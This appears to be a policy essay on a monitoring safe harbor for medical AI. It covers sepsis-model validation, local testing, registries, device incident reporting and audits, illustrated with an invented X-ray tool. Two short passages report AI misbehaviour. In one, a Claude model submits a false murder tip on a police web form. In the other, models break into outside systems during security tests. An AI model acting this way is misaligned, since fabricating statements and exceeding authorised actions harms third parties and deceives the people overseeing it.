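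In 2018 the health record software company Epic Systems released a model that warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019.

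They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. Random guessing would score 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 67% of these cases. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, the group a warning could have helped most.

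According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had defined sepsis differently, relying on billing codes and dating its onset to when a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used an imprecise definition. Two tests of the same model, both done in good faith, can therefore produce different results, so a safe harbor would have to define the condition before testing begins.

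*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites tests at other hospitals with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that a follow-up at nine hospitals found the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses.

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems that had each tuned it. It outperformed the first version at all four, but its performance still varied a good deal between them.

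| Health system | AUC | Score cutoff that catches 60% of cases | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

If Michigan had used Emory's cutoff, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, perhaps far fewer. The last column matters because the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count result, as Epic advises against relying on the model's scores for them. If those patients count as misses, the 60% at Michigan falls to about 42%. A developer whose legal protection depended on reporting figures would have to report such exclusions too.

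By August 2025, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 organizations still used the first, even after a bad result for it had been published.

### The test, step by step

Radiologists now have professional guidelines for this work. The *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which the American College of Radiology (2026) approved at its annual meeting, covers most of the steps a safe harbor would need but leaves the choice of numbers to each practice. The invented X-ray tool can supply some examples.

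In a silent run, the hospital tests the tool before using it, first on X-rays from its archive and then on new ones as they arrive, but hides the flags from the staff treating the patients. The flags therefore cannot influence the radiologists' reports. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British hospital trust testing chest X-ray software this way. A silent run is hard to do once the tool is in use. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions of the sepsis model silently, but the hospitals already depended on its alerts.

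Silent trials have no standard method. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov et al., 2026) found 75 examples published from 2015 to 2025, with wide variation in how researchers described and justified them. Some trials used measures with no clinical value, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). A statute that required only "a silent trial" would therefore not guarantee much about the quality of the testing.

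**Trusted answer.** The hospital compares the tool's results with the radiologists' reports on every X-ray, flagged or not. A second radiologist rereads every X-ray where the two differ, and a sample of the others.

The college wants test images from a range of scanner makers, models and settings. But even a hospital with 100 collapsed lungs a year soon runs short of cases when it breaks its results down by patient group and equipment. If 20 of those cases were X-rayed on a portable machine, the system would miss one on average at 95% sensitivity and three at 85%. The hospital could spot a gross failure on that machine but might miss a moderate one.

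**Go or no-go limit.** The college's guidelines recommend setting acceptable results before the test and excluding the vendor from the group that decides on deployment. Without a limit set in advance, a hospital that has already paid for the tool may find reasons to accept a poor result. In a test of 100 cases, the hospital could reject the tool if it had 11 or more misses, the same threshold that would suit a regulator's investigations.

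The hospital repeats the count every three months and after any software update or change of scanner. Three months of cases are too few to judge the system, so each quarterly count should cover the past 12 months.

The hospital decides in advance how many misses will make it stop using the X-ray tool and who can order that. It can also watch for warning signs that don't depend on knowing patients' diagnoses, such as a sudden drop in flags after a new scanner arrives. If the hospital switches the tool off, staff only have to go back to reading images in order of arrival. Staff who depend more heavily on a system would need to practice working without it.

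Little is known about how well hospitals carry out these last steps. The review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how organizations monitor, adapt and retire models in routine practice.

The guidelines also state that they do not set a legal standard of care, and the college warns against using them in lawsuits over a practitioner's decisions. A safe harbor that adopted them would give them a legal role the college did not intend. The safe harbor would also have to consider the hospital, which will do the testing and bear the legal risk if only the developer gets protection. A hospital that measures 85% sensitivity and keeps using the tool has created evidence against itself, so it may be as reluctant to test as an unprotected developer.

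### Whether local tests can replace outside ones

Researchers usually check a medical model by external validation, which means testing it on data from somewhere other than where its developers built it. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* that this should not be the final test. Researchers often choose the outside data because it is available, not because it resembles the hospitals that will use the model. Passing on one or two such datasets is weak evidence that the model will work at the next hospital, or that it will still work at the same hospital in three years.

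Their argument is strongest for models that use data about how a hospital works as well as about patients' bodies. They write that if a model predicted readmissions equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, one would have to ask how, given how much patients and care differ. They would test the model in a silent run at each site before use, tune it on the data from that run, and keep testing it afterward.

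Other researchers see the limits of external validation but would not replace it with local testing. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) agree that one good external result proves little, but they call for more and better validation studies. *From bedside to bench* calls external validation essential for any tool used outside the setting where it was developed. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* holds that local tests may be enough to establish how a model performs at the one institution that will use it, but that a model meant for many institutions needs testing across them.

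The middle position seems right for a safe harbor. The X-ray tool is for sale to many hospitals, and a buyer needs some evidence before starting a silent run. If local tests were the only tests, 100 hospitals might separately discover a fault that one good study could have found. Tuning the model at each site also makes it hard again to compare hospitals, because they run different versions, and it left Wong and colleagues unable to say how the new sepsis model performs untuned.

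### How many hospitals test their AI

The newest national figures come from the American Hospital Association's 2024 technology survey, which had a response rate of about half. Of the hospitals that answered the questions on predictive AI, 71% used it through their health record system, for example for sepsis warnings. Among these users, 82% had tested at least some of their models for accuracy, 74% had tested for bias, and 79% had evaluated or monitored models after installing them. Most of the rest did not know whether they had.

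The share of hospitals that had checked all or most of their models rose in a year from 63% to 71% for accuracy and from 44% to 57% for bias. The American Hospital Association (2026) included AI in its survey again this year, but newer results on testing do not seem to be out yet.

Among hospitals in multi-hospital systems, 76% had tested all or most of their models for accuracy and 62% for bias, compared with 41% and 31% of independent hospitals. Critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly remote, also lagged behind other hospitals in testing for accuracy, at 59% against 74%. Money seems to be part of the reason. Nong and colleagues analyzed the 2023 answers and found that hospitals with higher profit margins tested more often, as did those that built their own models, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*.

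These figures probably overstate how much hospitals test models on their own cases. The association asked about tests on data from the respondent's "hospital or health system", so a small hospital could answer yes because a large one in the same system had run the test. It did not ask how many cases a test included. The figures also may not cover tools that read X-rays, since the questions were about models that show their results in the health record.

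### A hospital with ten cases a year

Suppose a small hospital buys the invented X-ray tool. It takes 1,000 chest X-rays a year, of which about 10 show a collapsed lung.

| Invented example: 10 true cases in one year | Sensitivity 95% | Sensitivity 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected misses | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Chance of no misses | 60% | 20% |
| Chance of two or more misses | 9% | 46% |
| Chance of three or more misses | 1% | 18% |

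Even after a year of perfect checking, the hospital cannot tell which column it belongs in. If a safe harbor required a measured sensitivity of at least 90%, the tool could miss at most one of the hospital's cases. About 9% of the small hospitals where the tool works well would fail, and 54% of those where it does worse would pass.

The hospital could learn more from its archive than from waiting for new cases. If it ran the tool on X-rays from the past five years, it would have about 50 true cases. The tool would miss an expected 2.5 of them at the higher sensitivity and 7.5 at the lower. Rejecting the tool at six or more misses would catch 78% of the sites where it has the lower sensitivity and wrongly reject it at about 4% of the sites where it has the higher. But the old X-rays are a fair test only if the hospital still uses the same scanners, and they cannot reveal a decline that starts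 next year.

Small hospitals have to pool their cases to detect whether the tool does badly on their type of scanner. Twenty hospitals with the same type would have 200 true cases a year. If the tool did badly on that scanner, it would miss about 30 of them instead of 10, a clear difference.

Pooling works only if the hospitals are alike in whatever affects the tool's accuracy. Suppose the scanner is fine, but the tool's sensitivity is 85% at three of the 20 hospitals because their staff X-ray more patients lying down, which can make a collapsed lung harder to see. The expected total would then be 13 misses in 200 cases, for a sensitivity of 93.5%. All 20 hospitals would pass, including those three. Statisticians can adjust each hospital's estimate using its own results, but with only ten cases per hospital, the estimate will stay close to the group's average.

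A hospital could not have learned from the sepsis model's average performance whether the model worked there. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies of the first version, covering 922,754 cases, and got an AUC of 0.65. It also calculated that 99.7% of the variation between results reflected real differences rather than chance.

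A sensible rule for small hospitals would require each one to test the system on archived cases, add a complete record of its new cases to a pool shared with other hospitals, and review every miss. A radiologist could look through 13 missed X-rays in an afternoon and might well notice that most of the patients were lying down. If a group's pooled results fell below the limit, every hospital in the group would have to investigate. The developer's protection at a small hospital would depend on complete records and the group's results, because chance would largely determine whether that hospital passed on its own results.

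### What a registry can add

A registry such as the American College of Radiology's Assess-AI could collect the pooled cases. It already covers software for detecting collapsed lungs and about a dozen other uses. Each site sends information about the images and equipment, the AI's results, patient demographics, and the de-identified text of the radiologist's report. In return, the site sees how often the AI and the radiologists agreed and how that rate compares with national figures and similar facilities, according to the college's *Assess-AI FAQs*.

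A large language model reads each radiologist's report and extracts whether the radiologist found the condition, so nobody has to reread the images. The college calls the result "surrogate ground truth". This makes it practical to check every X-ray, including those the X-ray tool did not flag, but it also adds a source of error. If the language model misread one in 1,000 normal reports as describing a collapsed lung, it would add about ten false cases at a hospital with 10,000 X-rays. The X-ray tool would correctly have flagged few if any of them, but those it did not flag would be counted as misses. Its measured sensitivity would fall from 95% to about 86%, so a hospital with no problem would look like one of the bad ones.

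The remedy takes little work, because a human needs to review only the disagreements. Here a radiologist would reread about 15 unflagged X-rays a year, of which five would be real misses and ten would be mistakes by the language model. The college gives sites software for investigating such cases locally. A safe harbor should require sites to investigate them and send back the corrected counts.

Assess-AI compares a site with others of the same region, type, trauma level, and urban or rural setting. None of these groupings would isolate the hospitals with older scanners, but the registry also collects equipment data, so it could group sites by equipment too.

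The college has published the registry's technical design, but apparently no results yet on how well any product performs. Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reported that only four health systems were fully live, with dozens more signing up. This shows that routine data collection is feasible, but it doesn't show that the registry finds sites with poor results.

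The college is working on accreditation for sites that use AI, and its council may approve the program in spring 2027, according to AuntMinnie's *SIIM*. Accreditation could spare hospitals and developers the uncertainty that Ohio businesses face over whether they qualify for a legal defense. But if the accreditor checked only whether a hospital had a testing policy, the small hospital that tested ten cases would be accredited as easily as the large one that tested a hundred.

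### Who pays

Sites receive no dedicated payment for testing AI, so the cost is hardest on small ones. In the invented example, full checking costs $8,000 a year, which comes to $0.80 per X-ray at a large hospital but would be $8 at a small one. Much of the work, such as connecting the software and holding review meetings, takes about as long at either.

Staff may be harder to find than money. *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States* lists a lack of dedicated staff, technical infrastructure, funding and data among the obstacles at rural hospitals. Only 37% of independent hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, compared with 86% of those in larger systems. A strict duty to test could lead rural hospitals to give up AI. A loose duty would become a formality, because a small hospital would run its ten cases, probably see one miss or none, and file the form.

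It makes sense for developers to pay for testing, since they get the legal protection and can spread the cost over all their customers, but they would have little reason to pay for it at small sites. At a hospital with a tenth of the X-rays, protection saves the developer a tenth as much, or about $1,000 a year where the tool works well and $3,000 where it does worse. The developer would leave small hospitals out of the safe harbor, or stop selling to them if it had to include them.

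The developer could instead charge every customer the same fee per X-ray. With 100 small hospitals added to the 100 large ones, testing would cost $1.6 million a year for 1.1 million X-rays, or about $1.45 each. Large hospitals would then pay almost twice what their own testing costs, and some would presumably switch to a competitor outside the safe harbor. Using a registry would lower the total. The Assess-AI registry charges from $1,500 for the smallest practices to $12,500 for the largest, plus $500 to register, although a hospital also has to supply staff time. If that fee is annual, even the lowest exceeds the $1,000 that protection is worth to the developer at a small hospital where the tool works. Whoever pays, the developer should not do the analysis, since it has an interest in the result.

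Insurers have weaker reasons to pay for testing. A liability insurer could offer a discount to hospitals that test, but a small hospital with one miss every two years would have few claims to prevent, and a legal shield for the hospital would leave even fewer. Health insurers could add a small payment for each scan read with a tested tool. But each insurer covers only some of the patients who benefit from the testing, so each would rather another insurer paid.

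Medicare is better placed to pay, because it covers patients at nearly every hospital and the government can also use the safety data. It could pay a fixed sum to each small hospital that delivered complete figures, whether the figures were good or bad. But taxpayers would then be paying to test a commercial product. It might be fair for developers to pay for testing at hospitals large enough for the legal protection to be worth the cost. At small hospitals, developers would contribute what the protection there is worth to them, and public money would cover the rest. The public money should be spent on getting complete records for the pool, because a hospital with ten cases has too few for a reliable result of its own, however much it is paid.

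## Getting failures reported by developers and users, and checking the reports

Local tests can show that the hypothetical X-ray tool misses too many collapsed lungs, but not that night staff have stopped looking at its flags or that an update has attached results to the wrong patients. A regulator usually learns of failures like these only if somebody reports them. A monitoring safe harbor therefore needs rules on who reports what, and a way to check whether the reports are true.

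### What reaches the FDA

The FDA keeps reports about medical devices in its Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience database, known as MAUDE. A manufacturer normally has 30 days to report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to. The same deadline applies to a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. If the manufacturer has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public, it has five days to report. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries within ten working days, but they do not have to report malfunctions. Individual doctors and patients can choose whether to report.

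*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. About 91% of the reports described malfunctions. Two described deaths, but there was no sign that the device was to blame in either case.

The researchers write that fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. Their own table suggests that the 98% figure is too high. It sorts the reports by product code, the FDA's label for a type of device, and the four largest codes account for 776 reports, or 82%, so four devices could hardly account for more than that. The reports are still very concentrated, with 63% coming from a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a smartphone-based blood glucose monitor. Neither is much like the radiology software that makes up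 most of the FDA's list of AI devices.

Babic and colleagues point out that the makers of those two products may be more diligent about reporting. Nobody can tell, because MAUDE doesn't record how widely each product is used. A small number of reports is just as hard to interpret. A platform that lets clinicians monitor heart rhythms remotely had only two reports, but both described emergency alerts that never reached their intended recipients.

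Many of the reports lack the details needed to investigate them. All 943 lacked the location of the event (compared with about 90% for devices in general), 32% lacked its date (about 22%) and 30% lacked the reporter's occupation (about 13%). Without locations, a regulator could not use the reports to find the ten hospitals where the X-ray tool does worse. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) reviewed 429 reports about AI devices and found that 108 might have involved the AI itself and another 148 contained too little information to tell.

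Reports also come in late. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined manufacturers' reports on all kinds of devices from September 2019 to December 2022. Of more than 4.4 million reports, 13.6% (about 600,000) were definitely late. The figure of nearly a third in news stories also includes reports with missing or invalid dates, as Schneider (2025) explains in *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*. Manufacturers filed over two-thirds of the late reports more than six months after learning of the event, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *1 in 3 FDA safety reports filed late*. Three manufacturers were responsible for about half of the late reports, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *About One Third of Medical Device Adverse Events* (2025), so the FDA could greatly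 reduce late reporting by pursuing a few companies.

### Errors that nobody has to report

MAUDE's main weakness for AI is that the rules treat each failure as a separate event. Better forms and punctual reporting by manufacturers would not fix this. Babic and colleagues give the example of software that puts a patient's chance of having a disease at 80%. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the software may still be working properly, since it also implied a 20% chance of that. But if it gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, something is wrong that no single patient's report could reveal.

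The X-ray tool has the same problem. Its maker promises that it will find 95% of collapsed lungs, so five misses in 100 cases are expected. If it misses 15 in 100 at one hospital, that is ten too many, but nobody can tell which ten. The maker could attribute each miss to the ordinary error rate, and might never file a report if no patient was seriously harmed. Nor is drift, a decline in the tool's accuracy over time, a reportable event.

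Staff also have reasons not to report failures. Doctors who find a tool useless may just ignore it, and uselessness is not a malfunction. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys of health professionals about all kinds of medical devices. About 45% had come across an adverse event, but only about 17% had ever reported one. Results varied widely between surveys, and because the surveys counted people rather than events, they don't show what share of failures staff report. But they suggest that the one-in-ten reporting rate assumed for the X-ray tool is not absurdly low.

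These missing reports matter because problems with the way people use AI devices are about four times as likely to harm patients as technical ones. Macquarie University's *AI-enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* describes the analysis behind this estimate, which covered 266 MAUDE events. Only 7% of them, or about 19, were problems of use, so the ratio is rough, with a plausible range of 2.5 to 7. Automatic logs would miss many such problems, because a log can record that the tool flagged an X-ray at 2 a.m. but may not record that nobody was there to see it.

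Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers file a quarterly update on changes to their training data and to the conditions in which customers use the device. European device law already similarly requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents if the rise could change the balance of a device's benefits and risks. But a manufacturer can only report a trend it has looked for. An editorial accompanying Everhart and colleagues' study, quoted in BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025), calls active surveillance of routine health data "essential" and MAUDE a useful addition to it. A safe harbor could likewise use regular counts to measure known errors and individual reports to find errors nobody thought to count.

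### How carmakers report crashes

American carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, so no federal regulator approves an automated driving system before it goes on the road. Some states require permits, including California, where a company needs one to test or deploy driverless vehicles. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), relies on information gathered after deployment. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the current reporting rules, which took effect in June 2025 and run for three years. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving at least some of the time, and "Level 2" systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver stays engaged.

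A company has five days to report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it and the crash killed someone, sent someone to the hospital, involved a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist, or set off an air bag. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if any vehicle needed towing. Companies report less serious crashes of automated driving systems monthly, generally when the damage is likely to exceed $1,000.

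None of these triggers requires the company to decide whether its software was at fault, only to establish simple facts such as whether a vehicle was towed. A company also has to report as soon as it has "notice" of a crash, and an unverified allegation in a news story, customer complaint or lawsuit counts as notice. A safe harbor for the X-ray tool could set an equally simple trigger by requiring a report whenever a radiologist documents a collapsed lung on an X-ray that the tool did not flag. Whether the miss was an acceptable error would be decided later.

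The order has stronger penalties than most reporting rules. A company that fails to report on time, fully or truthfully can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, and up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. NHTSA publishes most of each report, but a company can ask it to withhold the software version, whether the vehicle was operating within the conditions it was designed for, and the written description of the crash. If NHTSA agrees, outsiders cannot tell whether an update made the vehicles safer.

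Some reports still contain errors. NHTSA found that companies had classified some Level 2 systems as automated driving systems and some automated driving systems as Level 2, and it is working with them to correct the errors.

The reports give only the number of crashes, so calculating a crash rate also requires the companies' mileage. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, publishes its mileage. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared the company's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. They found 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse, and 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

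Those are big differences, and outsiders can check much of the crash data against the federal reports. The main uncertainty is in the comparison group, because many minor crashes between human drivers are never reported to police and the researchers had to estimate how many. The study was also too small to establish much about deaths. American drivers are involved in about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so at that rate 56.7 million miles would produce fewer than one. The findings apply only to one company's cars in a few cities. If a company keeps its mileage private, outsiders can't calculate its crash rate from the same federal reports.

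The maker of the X-ray tool would find it easier to supply the denominator, the number of X-rays read, but harder to establish which readings were wrong. A missed collapsed lung may leave no evidence except a delay in the patient's treatment, whereas a crash leaves wreckage.

### Protecting the people who report

Staff may keep quiet about failures because they fear punishment or a lawsuit. Aviation has the longest experience with this problem. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a confidential reporting program in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports the following year.

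Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report unsafe events to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA's analysts remove names and other identifying details, then alert the FAA or others to hazards. If a pilot reports an inadvertent violation within ten days, the FAA can still record the violation but will usually not impose a fine or suspension. This protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation within the previous five years.

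The system has received more than two million reports, but that total doesn't show how much the waiver of penalties contributed, because confidentiality and trust in NASA probably matter too. NASA also warns that the reports can't be used to measure how often incidents occur, because people choose what to report. For example, a pilot who thinks the FAA saw a mistake has a stronger reason to file than one who is sure nobody did.

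The waiver also stops well short of a liability shield. An injured passenger can still sue the airline.

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets hospitals and other health care providers send accounts of errors to outside groups called patient safety organizations, which analyze them and give advice. A patient's lawyers generally cannot obtain these accounts or use them in court. They can still obtain the medical record, interview witnesses and hire experts, so the patient keeps the ordinary means of proving a claim.

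In 2019 the health department's inspector general found that 59% of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organization, and that 97% of those considered it valuable. This is decent evidence that hospitals will join, but their own opinion of the benefits doesn't show that patients were safer. The Act called for a network of databases to combine reports from across the country. The network published its first figures in 2019, 14 years after the Act passed.

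According to the health department, the privilege does not cover records that a hospital makes to meet some other legal duty. If a safe harbor required hospitals to count the X-ray tool's misses, the privilege would probably not cover those counts. A lawyer could then ask for them, which would make hospitals more reluctant to count.

The drafters could treat counts and staff accounts differently. Counts of X-rays, true cases and misses would be compulsory and public, and the statute would specify whether patients may use them in court. Staff accounts of what went wrong, such as a nurse's admission that the ward had been ignoring flags for a month, would be voluntary and confidential, and would go to a body that cannot discipline anyone. The developer would need these accounts to fix the fault, so it would receive a version without names.

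Protection for staff would not cover people outside the hospital and the company who find faults by probing the software, and they face different legal risks.

### What AI developers must report today

New laws require AI developers to report incidents, but most of these laws focus on disasters. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include a loss of control over a model that injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The office's first annual summary, which will be anonymized, is due from January 2027, so the public has no figures from the law yet.

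New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. A similar law in Illinois, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. The maker of the X-ray tool would not have to report anything under any of these laws, because its model is far too small and its failures harm one patient at a time.

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act will require the provider of a "high-risk" system, a category that includes many medical and hiring tools, to collect and analyze data on its performance for as long as people use it. Article 73 will require the provider to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread violation or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. For AI already covered by European medical device law, Article 73 will require reports only of violations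 of fundamental rights, because the device rules cover injuries.

These duties have no track record either. The Act originally applied them to most high-risk uses from August 2026 and to AI in products such as medical devices from August 2027. The "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves those dates to December 2027 and August 2028.

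### A clock that starts too late

All of these deadlines start when a company learns of an incident, and a case in Philadelphia shows how long that can take.

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on the Philadelphia police department's page about unsolved murders. It falsely claimed to recall seeing someone who matched a description near the scene. The model had been generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited actions such as logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. WADK's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7.

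The harm was slight because the department had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) calls the real-world impact of this and similar cases minimal. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable".

Of the 81 days between the tip and the notice, 72 passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. The notice came nine days later, so it would have met a 15-day deadline that started on discovery. (California's law probably did not apply, since the tip injured nobody.) A shorter deadline would have brought the notice forward by a few days at most.

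A safe harbor should therefore set a deadline for detecting failures as well as for reporting them. For the X-ray tool, the clock could start when the hospital's records first contain evidence of a failure, whether or not anyone has read them. Software could compare each radiologist's report with the tool's log every night. If the two disagreed, the hospital and developer would have 30 days from that night to confirm the miss and report it. This would remove much of the benefit companies get from not looking for failures, which is the main flaw in the RISE Act's 30-day rule.

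An open-ended system such as a web-browsing agent has no radiologist's report to compare with its log, so its developer would have to search the logs for actions that look wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, or records of what its models had done. A first stage picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. A rule could require such a search every month, but it would find only the kinds of failure its designers thought to describe.

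### A minimum report

The gaps in MAUDE and the missing mileage in the crash reports suggest six items that every report should include. The entries below describe one missed case at one of the hospitals using the invented X-ray tool.

| Item | Invented entry | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Version 4.2, installed March 3 | Nobody can tell whether an update caused or cured the fault |
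| Site | Hospital name, older portable scanner | Local faults disappear into the national average |
| Use | Sorting the night queue, no radiologist on duty | A problem with staffing looks like a problem with the software |
| Outcome | Collapsed lung not flagged, X-ray read five hours later, patient needed a chest drain | The regulator cannot separate serious misses from harmless ones |
| Number of uses | 2,500 X-rays and 25 true cases this quarter | There is no failure rate |
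| How the truth was established | Radiologist's report, confirmed by a second reader who could not see the flags | A reader cannot tell an AI error from a human one |

Existing report forms suit hardware better than software. *Materiovigilance in Perspective*, a review of how countries monitor device safety, lists the details that reports usually need. These include the batch number, expiry date and shelf life, which mean little for software.

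In one MAUDE report that Babic and colleagues describe, a heart analysis came back negative, but the patient later had severe chest pain and a scan showed that the result was wrong. The company reported an injury, then investigated and found that a human analyst, not the software, had made the mistake. Such reports should be easy to correct, but the correction should stay attached to the original so that a company cannot explain away its failures unnoticed.

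Software could fill in the version, site and number of uses. Staff would have to add the rest, which might take ten minutes for each miss. At a hospital where the tool misses 15 collapsed lungs a year, that comes to two and a half hours a year.

### Who checks the figures

A company's honest report on its own failures can still be wrong. When Anthropic first looked for cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests, it searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three. It had overlooked another set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic discovered that set in August 2026 while assembling material for an outside check by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

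METR's work that autumn also shows how a published report can sound more certain than the private version. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

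The subject was the pace of research, not injuries to customers, but a developer under a safe harbor would have the same opportunity. It could publicly report a sensitivity of "about 90%" and withhold the analysis suggesting that the true figure might be 86%.

METR could check Anthropic only on terms the company had agreed to. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in their earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication or redacted any part, though it made no redactions. The terms were better by November, when METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR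 had found most informative. The company explained that the details could help other developers move faster.

Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment for this work, but companies give it access to their models and free use of them. An evaluator that needs a company's goodwill for its next study is in a weak position to publish harsh findings. From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers to undergo an independent audit every year. A safe harbor could go further by having the regulator choose the auditor, set the fee and collect it from the developer. The developer could ask the auditor to leave out trade secrets, but not the counts of uses and failures.

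### How many records to check

An auditor can catch a false report without rereading every X-ray. Suppose one of the ten bad hospitals had 15 misses last year, but the developer prepared the figures and reported only five.

If the auditor picks 500 of the hospital's 10,000 X-rays at random, each of the ten hidden misses has a 5% chance of being included, so the chance of catching at least one is only about 40%. It is much better to start with the hospital's own radiology reports, which describe 100 collapsed lungs. Checking the log to see whether the tool flagged 30 of those might take a morning, and would give the auditor about a 98% chance of catching at least one hidden miss.

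This works only if the developer cannot alter the log or choose the cases. The hospital should keep its own copy of the log, and the auditor should draw the sample from the hospital's records, without warning. An independent radiologist should also reread some X-rays that everyone had called normal.

Auditing all 100 hospitals every year would still be expensive. Suppose the regulator audits ten, chosen at random. If the developer has hidden misses at all ten bad hospitals, there is about a 67% chance the regulator will audit at least one of them.

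Whether that is enough to deter the developer depends on what it would lose if caught. Under a safe harbor that requires a sensitivity of at least 90%, the developer would have to fix the tool at the ten hospitals if it reported the true figures, and retraining costs $200,000 a year. If an audit exposed false figures and the developer lost its protection only at the hospital concerned, it would lose about $30,000. On average, one of the ten would be audited each year, so lying would save $200,000 a year and cost about $30,000.

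If the developer instead lost its protection at all 100 hospitals, back to the start of the year, it would lose $1.2 million. A roughly two-in-three chance of losing that much is an expected loss of about $0.8 million, four times what the developer would save by lying. The rule should apply only to deliberate or reckless falsehoods. A developer that made an honest mistake could keep its protection if it corrected the figures promptly, because punishing every error so heavily would discourage developers from admitting to any.

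Loss of protection cannot be the only penalty, because it would do little to deter a developer that expects few claims. False figures can also mislead hospitals and the regulator even if no patient sues. A daily fine like NHTSA's would deter such a developer too, if the regulator were willing to impose it.

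## Protecting outsiders who find faults: evidence from cybersecurity

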